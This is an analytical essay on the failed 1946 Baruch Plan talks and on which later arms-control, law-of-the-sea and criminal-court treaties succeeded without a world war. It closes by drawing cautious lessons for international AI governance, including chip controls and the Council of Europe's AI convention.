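By the end of 1945, a world war had just ended, atomic bombs had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the victors had set up the UN. Governments had every apparent reason to want a treaty on the new weapon, but they failed to conclude one. This failure is the hardest case for anyone who credits the treaties of the 1940s to horror and the victors' leadership, since both were plentiful in 1946. It does not disprove the claim that sweeping treaties need a world war, but that claim is hard to reconcile with the nuclear treaties that two rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, concluded in the 1960s without another world war.

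### Why the American experts rejected a simple ban

The physicist Niels Bohr raised the idea of international control with Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944, before the bomb existed. He thought he had impressed Roosevelt, but according to Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, he mainly left the impression that he might be a security risk. The idea spread quickly after Hiroshima. Stalin agreed to a UN commission on atomic energy in December 1945, and the General Assembly created it in January 1946.

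The American government now needed a plan. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired a committee that gave the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran a federal electricity agency, led them. The others were three business executives and Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. They worked almost full time for seven weeks on what historians call the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

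In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) first looked for a way to make inspection work, but concluded unanimously that inspection alone could not work. Much of the process of producing atomic energy is the same for peaceful uses as for bombs, so a treaty that banned only production for bombs would depend on each government's good faith. A single plant for separating uranium might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check individual workers as well as instruments. Good scientists would not want such dreary jobs, and inspectors who fell behind the science could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Governments would also have a reason to cheat if they suspected one another of cheating.

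The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN. It would own the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and the plants that made bomb material, and do all research on atomic explosives. Governments and companies could carry on safer activities, such as running small research reactors, under license. Inspection would be much easier because any dangerous plant not run by the Authority would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its soil, the other countries would be alerted and would still have plants on their own soil.

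All this relied on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, which would give the Authority a definite thing to control. The consultants admitted that their task would have been vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. They also expected the Authority to supply "denatured" fuel that nobody could use in a bomb, but Zaidi and Dafoe point out that such fuel is impossible.

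The report was much vaguer about when the United States would give up its bombs. The Americans would share theoretical knowledge first and details of bomb design last. They would have to stop making bombs at some stage, but the report left the date to later decisions. Acheson's committee estimated that if a rival could build a bomb in five years, the first disclosures might shorten that time by up to a year.

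### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the report and changed it. In his speech to the UN commission on 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the international authority but demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. He wanted no great power to be able to veto that punishment in the Security Council. He also said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after governments had agreed on controls, put them into operation and fixed the penalties.

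Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later by proposing the opposite order. Governments would first ban the bomb and destroy all stocks within three months. They would consider how to ensure compliance only after that, according to OSTI's *international control*, a U.S. Department of Energy history.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
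| Who runs dangerous plants | International authority | International authority, with more mining and refining left to private firms | National governments |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | At a later stage, with no date | After controls are working | Within three months |
| What happens to violators | No fixed penalties; other states get early warning | Swift punishment, with no veto | Punishment under national law, with the veto intact |

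On 30 December 1946, ten members of the commission approved a report that included Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. A newspaper account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* describes Gromyko joining the debate for the first time since 17 December. The commission's report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Council sent the problem back to the commission in March 1947. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the U.S. Congress, traces the talks through two more reports. In the last one, in May 1948, the commission admitted that the talks had reached a stalemate. The United States wanted to suspend the commission's work, but the General Assembly pressed the commission to continue. The talks stopped in November 1949. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb that August, so there was no longer an American monopoly to bargain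 over.

### Rival explanations for the failure

Each side wanted the other to give up its main advantage first. The Americans had the bomb, and the Soviet Union had secrecy. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its science and of its uranium. Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have surveyed Soviet uranium and then stopped, having given up very little. Gromyko's plan was just as one-sided, because the United States would have destroyed its bombs with no way to find out whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

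A fairer schedule might have narrowed this gap, but inspection would still have been a problem. Inspectors thorough enough to reassure Washington would have learned where the Soviet plants were, and American bombers could then have attacked them. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have given the United States enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence. American fears of a secret program were reasonable too, since the 1949 Soviet test surprised most of the United States' intelligence and military planners.

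Baruch put much of his effort into removing the veto over punishment for violations. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought this was a mistake, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to threaten war or accept the violation, whatever the Security Council's voting rules. They were probably right about enforcement, but the veto also mattered to the Soviet Union because it expected the United States and its allies to dominate any new authority.

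The American monopoly made a deal less attractive in Washington. The army had shrunk after the war, and the bomb looked like a cheap way to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe. Many officials also expected to stay ahead for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked both the industry and the high-grade uranium to catch up soon. Ikenberry's theory predicts that a leading state will bargain when it expects to decline, and some of the evidence fits. The science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, and wanted to share scientific information. Groves expected a longer lead and wanted to keep the bomb until someone could enforce a ban on war itself. But the fit is not exact, because Groves also signed the letter in which Acheson's committee recommended the Lilienthal group's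 report.

The Soviet Union was determined to have a bomb, and Stalin ordered a crash program in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. The historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, examines cables from Stalin's files between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. On 7 November 1946 Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals because they left out international control. He suggested adding permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved two days later. The Soviet position did change, but mainly in response to bad publicity. Holloway cautions that the two men's close attention to the talks does not mean they thought an agreement was possible or desirable.

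Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb. He added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons."

Both governments were also negotiating in bad faith by the end. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946, about when Baruch gave his speech, the Truman administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement, and that both sides kept talking for propaganda. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, however, seems to have been a sincere proposal.

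Of the explanations for the failure, the archives best support Soviet determination to build a bomb, and they support the inspection problem almost as well. They cannot show that Stalin would have refused every possible offer. A government willing to negotiate would also want a crash program as insurance, and nobody offered Stalin a deal that required the Americans to disarm early. Historians also know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. Still, Zaidi and Dafoe are probably right that the attempt would have failed even without some of these causes, and that better diplomacy would not have been enough. The changes they think might have made a difference are drastic, such as Stalin dying in the autumn of 1945.

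The treaties that succeeded had required less of governments. The Geneva Protocol let them keep their gas, the Genocide Convention had no inspectors, and the UN Charter let the great powers block any action against themselves. Baruch asked for almost everything those treaties had left out, including foreign control of mines and factories. The war had made such a plan thinkable, but it had also left the two strongest victors, the United States and the Soviet Union, as rivals. The Soviet Union saw the plan as a threat, and an order led by the victors could not produce a treaty that threatened one of them.

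### Nuclear treaties without a world war

President Eisenhower revived international cooperation in a more limited form in December 1953, when he proposed an agency to help countries use atomic energy peacefully. The Soviet Union was wary but joined the negotiations, and the resulting agency, the IAEA, began work in 1957.

The IAEA is much weaker than the authority proposed in 1946, which would have owned the world's uranium and run its dangerous nuclear plants. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the agency inspects national facilities and reports to a board of 35 governments, with 13 seats reserved for countries with advanced nuclear technology. The board can refer a violation to the Security Council, but the agency cannot punish anyone. It therefore relies on the kind of inspection that Lilienthal's consultants had rejected as a main safeguard.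 The arrangement has worked better than they expected, partly because it does not try to police the nuclear powers' weapons.

Public alarm about fallout led to the next agreement. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive ash, and scientists later found radioactive strontium in children's teeth. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a complete ban on tests but could not agree on inspection, since a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought them close to nuclear war, they agreed to a narrower ban. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Each side could detect those from a distance, so neither had to admit inspectors. The treaty did more for public health than for disarmament,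 because France and China stayed out and the superpowers moved their tests underground.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) went further. By the end of 1964 Britain, France and China had all tested bombs, and both superpowers worried about who would be next. The Soviet Union was especially worried about West Germany and objected to American plans for a shared NATO nuclear force, which the United States eventually dropped. In August 1967 the two superpowers submitted identical drafts of the treaty to a disarmament conference in Geneva. Both drafts left the article on inspection blank because the two sides had not yet agreed on it.

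The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. States that had tested a bomb before 1967 may keep their weapons but may not give them to others, and they promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

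The superpowers could agree on the NPT in 1968 because their positions had become more equal. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarizes an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both gained from stopping the spread of the bomb. In 1946, by contrast, the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance.

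The superpowers also asked very little of themselves. The treaty's main prohibition applies to other states, so it is more like two leaders agreeing to keep everyone else out than like Ikenberry's bargain, in which the leader accepts limits. Still, the states without bombs had their own reasons to accept. Many feared a neighbor's bomb more than they wanted to build their own, and Ireland had campaigned for such a treaty since 1958.

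The NPT is a sweeping treaty, since most of its parties gave up the most powerful weapon in existence. Governments concluded it 23 years after the last world war. The missile crisis had frightened leaders but killed very few people. A defender of the general claim can still reply that the Second World War had created the two superpowers whose cooperation made the treaty possible.

### Nuclear arms control in 2026

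The United States and the Soviet Union began limiting their own arsenals only later, in bilateral treaties. The last of these was New START, which took effect in 2011 and capped the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia. According to Wasil and colleagues, Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, although both countries promised to stay within the limits. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two countries had already used. It expired on 5 February 2026 with no treaty to replace it.

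The NPT and the 1963 test ban are still in force, but the IAEA's experience with Iran shows how much the agency depends on the great powers. An opposition group exposed secret Iranian nuclear work in 2002, and the agency's inspectors confirmed violations. UN sanctions then helped bring about a deal in 2015. The United States left the deal in 2018, while the agency was still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran then began to exceed the deal's limits, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

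The rules for states without nuclear weapons have lasted longer than the rules that limited the two largest arsenals. This fits Schweller's view that institutions bind weak states more easily than strong ones.

### Lessons for AI and criticism of the comparison

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, and many of the lessons from 1946 are warnings. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that rivals will not consider a plan fair if it locks in one country's lead. They doubt that a multilateral agreement is likely until the major powers share some idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like and what they would gain from restraint.

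Zaidi and Dafoe take some encouragement from the fact that in 1946, within a year of Hiroshima, the United States officially proposed handing atomic weapons to an international body, although it was the only country that had them. A shocking new technology and a sense of crisis can make radical ideas respectable, but the support may be brief and partly cynical. They also warn that secrecy damages policy. Much of the American public believed in a single "atomic secret" that the country could keep, even though scientists kept explaining that the basic physics was already public.

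Other writers prefer the later, more modest agreements. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly over a dangerous technology. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, cites the superpower arms talks of the 1970s as a hopeful sign because they showed that bitter rivals could cooperate. These lessons are sensible, but the partial measures did not stop the arms race. The nuclear stockpile had passed 10,000 weapons by 1959 and kept growing for decades after the test ban. Similar AI treaties could attract many members while the most dangerous projects continued.

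Critics of the comparison think nuclear energy and AI are too different. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, points out that nuclear energy involves a well-defined set of techniques and specific materials, while "AI" covers a huge range of uses that are difficult to contain. Bombs are expensive to build and hard to hide, and he expects AI weapons to be neither. He also sees no political appetite for an AI agency as elaborate as the IAEA. The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, did not mention one. The UN is also badly suited to dealing directly with the private companies that build most advanced AI.

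The 1946 plan was workable in theory because atomic energy depended on uranium. The closest equivalent in AI is the advanced computer chip, a physical object with a concentrated supply chain. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, recommend controlling chips for this reason but admit that the comparison has limits. Chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive. Someone can also leak or steal the file that contains a trained model, which has no real nuclear parallel. Baker, whose work Hatz also reviews, is more optimistic and thinks checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as it is for some nuclear treaties, if governments concentrate on hardware and develop the methods in advance.

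Zaidi and Dafoe mention a difference that may matter more than any of these. Once a country can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate, additional weapons add little to its security. They see no similar point at which further AI advances would add little. If there is none, the leading countries may never reach the kind of balance that made the NPT possible. Hendrycks and colleagues try to solve this problem with "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction," in which each power deters the others from racing for dominance by being able to attack their AI infrastructure. That might create mutual vulnerability, but it would also give governments a standing reason to attack each other's data centers.

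Hatz defends comparing AI to nuclear weapons even where the comparison fits badly, because it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. This is a good reason to study the history, but not to copy its institutions. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the attempt to control the bomb happened only once, and that a single large shock might have changed the result. They therefore put less weight on the failure itself than on how officials formed their beliefs, misread their rivals and changed their minds.

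## Comparing treaties made with and without a world war

If sweeping treaties need both a world war and a victor-led order, governments should have concluded them only where both were present. To test this, the table below shows whether each of seventeen attempts came within about ten years after a war-scale catastrophe, and whether one state, or a coalition that agreed on its aims, had enough power to set the main terms.

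| Attempt | Catastrophe first? | One dominant state or united coalition? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague Conferences, 1899 and 1907 | No | No | Laws of war concluded; arms limits failed |
| League Covenant, 1919 | Yes | Borderline | Concluded without the United States |
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Yes | Borderline | Concluded; United States joined in 1975 |
| Kellogg-Briand Pact, 1928 | Yes, just | No | Concluded |
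| General disarmament conference, 1932–37 | No | No | Failed |
| UN Charter, 1945 | Yes | Yes | Concluded |
| Atomic energy talks, 1946–49 | Yes | No | Failed |
| Havana trade charter, 1948 | Yes | Yes | Failed |
| Genocide Convention, 1948 | Yes | No | Concluded; United States joined in 1988 |
| Geneva Conventions, 1949 | Yes | No | Concluded |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | No | No | Concluded |
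| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No | No | Concluded |
| Law of the Sea Convention, 1982 | No | No | Concluded without the United States |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | No | Yes, by the end | Concluded |
| World Trade Organization, 1994 | No | Yes | Concluded |
| Rome Statute, 1998 | No | Yes | Concluded without the United States |
| Inspection protocol for germ weapons, 2001 | No | Yes | Failed |

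These cases are not a random sample, and they are too few to estimate how much a world war raises the chance of a treaty. But one clear exception would still refute the claim.

Several answers in the table are open to dispute. The Kellogg-Briand Pact falls just inside the ten-year window and would fall outside an eight-year one. Deaths alone are also a poor guide. The Taiping Rebellion in China, which ended in 1864, may have killed 20 million people, yet nobody credits it with the first Geneva Convention, signed that August. The second question is even harder to answer. The table gives "no" for 1968 and 1972 because the United States and the Soviet Union were rivals, but they submitted identical drafts of both treaties and could reasonably be called a coalition of two.

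### The cases that followed a world war

The UN Charter is the only success in the table with a clear "yes" to both questions. The Havana charter, which would have created an International Trade Organization, had the same advantages but failed. The United States dominated the talks because its economy was by far the largest and the Soviet Union stayed away. Fifty-three countries signed the charter in March 1948, but Congress never approved it, and President Truman stopped seeking its approval in 1950. The GATT, a more modest tariff agreement from 1947, took its place.

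For the atomic talks, the answer to the second question is no, because the victors had split. The same split did not prevent the Genocide Convention or the Geneva Conventions, which were much less intrusive.

The years from 1919 to 1925 are a borderline case. The winners wrote the League Covenant together, but the strongest of them, the United States, did not join. Sources differ on who was responsible for the Geneva Protocol. Tuzmukhamedov, in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, credits it to the "victorious powers joined by others," but the conference minutes show that Switzerland and Poland changed the result.

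The League's general disarmament conference then tried to go further by drafting a wider treaty, which would have made the ban on gas depend on reciprocity and the ban on germ weapons unconditional. According to Goldblat (1997), attempts in the 1930s to ban these weapons completely failed. By then the gas attacks of the First World War were some fifteen years in the past, and Germany was rearming.

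### The Hague Conferences of 1899 and 1907

No war prompted the first Hague Conference. Tsar Nicholas II of Russia proposed it in August 1898 to limit armaments, and 26 of the world's 59 independent states sent delegates the following May. Baker (2009), in *Hague Peace Conferences (1899 and 1907)*, mentions the suspicion that Russia could not afford to keep pace with British and German arms spending. But the tsar was also genuinely interested in the work of Ivan Bloch, a Polish banker who thought that war was becoming less workable as a way to pursue national interests. No state dominated, since France and Russia were allied against Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy, while Britain stood alone.

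In ten weeks the delegates agreed on three conventions and three declarations on weapons. The most important convention, on land warfare, came with the Hague Regulations, which define who counts as a lawful combatant and restrict how an army may treat prisoners, bombard towns and run occupied territory. All the signatories except China and Turkey had ratified the three conventions by 1901. The Nuremberg judges later found that the 1907 version of the land warfare rules had become customary law.

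The tsar did not get the arms limits he had asked for. Germany and the United States were unenthusiastic about them, and the conference merely resolved that lower military spending was "extremely desirable." The arbitration convention created a Permanent Court of Arbitration, but no state had to use it. Nobody monitored compliance with the rules on warfare, and the rules applied only if every state in a war was a party to them, so one outsider entering the war could release all the others from the rules.

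President Theodore Roosevelt proposed a second conference in 1904, but Russia was fighting Japan, so the conference did not meet until 1907. By then Russia was rebuilding its forces and no longer wanted to discuss limiting them, so in this case a war made a government less interested in arms control. Forty-three states attended for about eighteen weeks and adopted thirteen conventions. They again failed to agree on compulsory arbitration, and the international court they planned for captured ships was never established. War broke out before a third conference could meet.

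In *The Role and Importance of the Hague Conferences*, Hayashi quotes two critics who say the Hague laws "banned only those means and methods of combat that had no military utility." That is a fair description of much of the work on weapons, but it fits the rules on occupation less well, because these mattered a great deal to small countries that expected invasion. Belgium worried in 1899 that listing an occupier's rights would legitimize them. The Russian lawyer Fyodor Martens replied that the weak gain most when the law defines the duties of the strong. As a compromise, he proposed what is now called the Martens clause, under which general principles of law and humanity still protect civilians and soldiers where no written rule applies.

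The history of two proposals suggests that a world war can lead smaller states to accept unequal terms they had rejected in peacetime. In 1907, they rejected a proposed court in which great powers would have had permanent seats and the others would have taken turns. In 1945, many of the same states accepted that arrangement for the Security Council, which had far more power than the court would have had.

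### The Biological Weapons Convention

The 1925 Protocol allowed countries to stockpile germ weapons. In the early 1960s the superpowers discussed banning these stocks as part of complete disarmament, but reached no agreement. After several proposals in the General Assembly in 1966, governments began to treat gas and germ weapons as a subject separate from complete disarmament. Negotiating over both together delayed the talks, because governments found gas much harder to give up.

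Britain suggested banning germ weapons before chemical ones. President Nixon renounced germ weapons in November 1969, partly because his advisers thought them of little military use to a country with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union insisted on a single ban covering both kinds of weapon until 1971. On 5 August that year, the two superpowers submitted identical drafts. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, describes this as the final stage of talks that had begun in 1969. The General Assembly approved the text in December by 110 votes to none, with one abstention. The treaty opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975.

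Parties promise "never in any circumstances" to develop, make or keep germ weapons, and they must destroy any they have. These duties are strict, but the checks on compliance are very weak. A government that suspects another of a breach can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto an investigation of itself. The convention has fifteen articles and, as Tuzmukhamedov points out, is barely half as long as a single article of the 1993 chemical treaty.

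The Soviet Union took advantage of the Biological Weapons Convention's lack of verification. It was one of the three governments that kept the official text, yet it secretly ran a huge germ-weapons program until defectors exposed it. Governments spent much of the 1990s working on an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly, according to Wasil and colleagues, because inspectors might have learned companies' secrets. France and China had joined the convention only in 1984, and Israel did not sign it. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* now lists 189 parties. In December 2026, UN Secretary-General Guterres warned that they still have no way to verify compliance under the convention, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

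### The Law of the Sea Convention

By the late 1960s, coastal states were claiming wider stretches of ocean. Several Latin American countries claimed 200 nautical miles, Iceland and Britain were disputing cod fishing rights, and mining companies were interested in metals on the deep seabed. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed that the seabed beyond national limits belong to all humanity. A conference of some 160 states opened in 1973 and lasted nine years.

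No single power could dictate the terms. Developing countries held most of the votes, while the United States and the Soviet Union had the strongest navies and both wanted to keep straits open. The conference settled on a package that states had to accept or reject as a whole, without reservations. Coastal states got sovereignty over 12 miles of sea and control of fish, oil and other resources out to 200 miles. In return, every country's aircraft and ships, including warships, kept the right to pass through international straits.

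These are serious restrictions on things governments care about, and the convention backs them with compulsory dispute settlement, which lets one party take another to a court or tribunal without its consent to the particular case. However, states may opt out for military activities and some boundary disputes, and a tribunal cannot force anyone to obey. China, for example, ignored the 2016 South China Sea ruling.

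The United States voted against the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in April 1982 because the Reagan administration disliked its rules on seabed mining. Israel, Turkey and Venezuela also voted no, 130 states voted yes and 17 abstained. According to Kravik, the convention opened for signature in December 1982 but entered into force only in November 1994. Governments rewrote the mining rules that year, largely to satisfy the United States. Most industrial countries then joined, but the U.S. Senate has never consented to ratification. The U.S. Navy still follows most of the convention and relies on it as customary law.

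### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Chemical weapons were harder to ban than biological weapons, which had been removed from the negotiations, because armies still valued gas and its ingredients also had civilian uses. UNODA counts twelve years of talks on the Chemical Weapons Convention, ending in September 1992. Spring's *The Chemical Weapons Treaty* (1992), a skeptical paper for the Heritage Foundation, counts 23 years, including earlier discussions.

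Many of the main ideas came from talks between the superpowers. According to *Genesis and Historical Development*, a history by NACWC, the Indian agency that implements the treaty, a joint working group discussed controls on ingredients, a permanent secretariat, and routine and "challenge" inspections. In 1984 the United States submitted a draft that included systematic on-site inspections. The Soviet Union immediately dismissed it, but negotiators used it as the basis for their text. A chronology by the Federation of American Scientists records that in August 1987 the Soviet foreign minister accepted challenge inspections with no right of refusal.

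Meanwhile, Iraq was using gas against Iran. In March 1988 it also gassed its own Kurdish town of Halabja, killing as many as 5,000 people. An estimated 25 states had been working on chemical weapons in the 1970s and 1980s, and both superpowers worried about where the weapons would spread next. In June 1990 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev agreed to stop production once a treaty took effect and to cut their stocks to 5,000 tons each by 2002. The Soviet Union still existed then, so American dominance explains the last stage of the talks better than it explains the decisive concessions.

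The convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997, four days after the United States ratified it. SIPRI's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), a fact sheet from a Swedish peace research institute, called it the most comprehensive disarmament treaty ever negotiated. The contrast with 1925 is largest on inspection:

| | Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 |
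|---|---|---|---|
| Use in war | Illegal between parties | Illegal by implication | Illegal |
| Making and storing | Legal | Illegal | Illegal |
| Routine inspections | None | None | Military sites and private chemical plants |
| Response to a suspected violation | No procedure | Consultation or a complaint to the Security Council | Short-notice inspection |
| Standing body | None | None until a small support unit in 2006 | The OPCW, with its own inspectors |

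The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks what governments declare and watches them destroy their declared weapons. Any member state can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council vote against it within twelve hours. In the UN Security Council, by contrast, a single permanent member can veto a resolution. Moss, in *Establishing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, sees a broader change in which disarmament negotiators stopped presuming, as treaties traditionally had, that states would keep their word.

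The system has worked well on declared weapons. The United States and Russia together gave up almost 70,000 tons, and by July 2023 inspectors had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. It has worked less well on hidden weapons. No party requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, even though several accused others of cheating. Syria joined in 2013 but kept some of its weapons and used them. In August 2026, after the fall of the Assad government, inspectors confirmed the destruction of 42 undeclared Syrian bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) reports that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

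The convention has 193 members. Egypt and North Korea never signed it, and Israel signed but did not ratify.

### The World Trade Organization and the Rome Statute

The World Trade Organization (WTO) achieved in peacetime much of what the Havana charter had failed to achieve after the war. Governments were frustrated with the GATT, which barely covered services or patents and let a country that lost a dispute block the ruling. Talks began in Uruguay in 1986 and ended with 123 governments taking part. The United States and the European Community led, although Canada was the first to formally propose a new organization. The two leading powers then left the old GATT, so any country that refused the new package would have lost its guaranteed access to their markets.

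The agreement took effect in January 1995 and gave the WTO unusually strong powers for an international body. A ruling became binding unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it. Ikenberry's theory fits quite well here, since the leading state accepted limits in return for rules it liked. But as Schweller might have expected, the United States blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals body from 2017, and the body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. China joined only in 2001 and Russia in 2012. The WTO is also a doubtful example of a sweeping treaty, because its rules let governments put security before trade.

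The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, is clearly one. It lets foreign judges try presidents and generals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The General Assembly had asked for a study of such a court in 1948, but the Cold War stalled the idea until Trinidad and Tobago revived it in 1989 as a way to try drug traffickers. The killings in Bosnia and Rwanda then made it urgent. Together they took at most about a million lives, about a twentieth of the toll of a war-scale catastrophe.

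A group of mostly small and middle-sized states led the negotiations for the International Criminal Court, with strong support from a coalition of NGOs. Preparatory talks took three years and the final conference in Rome took five weeks. On 17 July 1998, 120 states voted for the statute, 7 voted against and 21 abstained. The United States, China and Israel were among the seven. The main US objection was that the court could try an American for a crime committed in a member's territory, whether or not the United States had joined. The United States was the dominant state of the 1990s, but it lost on the clause it cared about most, and the statute entered into force without US membership in July 2002.

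The International Criminal Court's prosecutor can open a case without a government's request if the judges agree, but the court has no police. Russia, China and India are not members. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on several of the court's judges.

### Which parts of the claim survive

A sweeping treaty can come about without a catastrophe on the scale of a world war. States concluded the Chemical Weapons Convention 48 years after the last world war, and it required the great powers to give up a weapon they held in large quantities. Gas attacks in the 1980s helped lead to it, but they killed thousands of people, not millions.

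The part about leadership fails too, at least as a general rule. The Hague Regulations and the Law of the Sea Convention came from conferences that nobody controlled, and the Rome Statute passed over the objections of the world's strongest state. Together, the two questions do not predict outcomes well, because every combination of answers in the table includes both a success and a failure.

A narrower version of the leadership claim is better supported. Weapons treaties seem to need the consent of the states with the most weapons to lose, rather than the leadership of one dominant state. The treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons all moved forward when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed, and the 1946 talks failed because they did not. Treaties about courts and the conduct of war can be made without that consent, but it is then hard to bind the states that matter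 most.

World wars may also make governments quicker and bolder. The UN Charter took less than a year to draft and less than four months to enter into force, while the Law of the Sea Convention took nine years to draft and another twelve to enter into force. But governments sometimes move quickly without a world war, since the first Hague Conference took ten weeks and the Biological Weapons Convention took about two years. The evidence for boldness is better, because no peacetime conference has produced anything comparable to the League or the UN, but with only two examples this could be a coincidence.

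A defender of the original claim could define "sweeping" more narrowly. The Hague delegates mostly banned weapons that nobody needed, the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the United States is not a party to the Law of the Sea Convention or the Rome Statute. These objections are reasonable, but the treaties that inspired the claim have the same weaknesses. The 1925 Protocol had no inspectors either, and the United States stayed out of the Genocide Convention for forty years.

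The Chemical Weapons Convention is a particularly hard counterexample to exclude by redefining which treaties count. Iraq had recently used gas on a large scale, and the United States had started making new chemical shells in 1987, so the 1993 convention can't be dismissed as a ban on an obsolete weapon. Any standard strict enough to exclude it would also exclude the Geneva Protocol. Limiting the claim to treaties that create a body with authority over war itself would make it correct, but it would then cover only the League Covenant and the UN Charter.

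The defender's better argument is that the wars left institutions behind. The UN General Assembly launched the Law of the Sea Convention and the Rome Statute, and it endorsed the Biological Weapons Convention. Without the UN, founded in 1945, these treaties might have had no forum. The Hague Conferences show that governments can write important law without such institutions. But the conferences had no inspectors and no court with power over an unwilling state, and the governments could not agree to limit any of their armies.

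## Whether an AI treaty would need a catastrophe on the scale of war

By early December 2026, governments had written one binding convention on AI and several voluntary commitments, but had not concluded a sweeping treaty. The convention is not yet in force and largely leaves out national security.

### What governments have agreed so far

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. The declaration acknowledged that the most capable AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, but it created no legal obligations. The summit also led several countries to set up AI safety institutes. The enthusiasm did not last. As Chesterman recounts, Britain and the United States had renamed their institutes within two years, and the 2025 summit, which many attendees thought was more of a trade show, replaced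 "AI Safety" with "AI Action."

Chesterman does not dismiss voluntary commitments, because human rights law also began with undemanding promises that many states accepted. The UN's 1948 declaration on human rights had no legal force. Governments adopted the binding covenant on civil and political rights eighteen years later, in 1966, and they may not have that long to agree on binding rules for AI.

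The binding convention comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Council of Europe (2026) calls it the first legally binding treaty of its kind. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024 and requires parties to keep their public authorities' use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, each party can apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures." According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway chose the principles, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU will rely on its own AI Act.

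By late October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to Eunews. The EU is not a member, so four more signatories still have to ratify, including at least three Council members. China and Russia have not signed.

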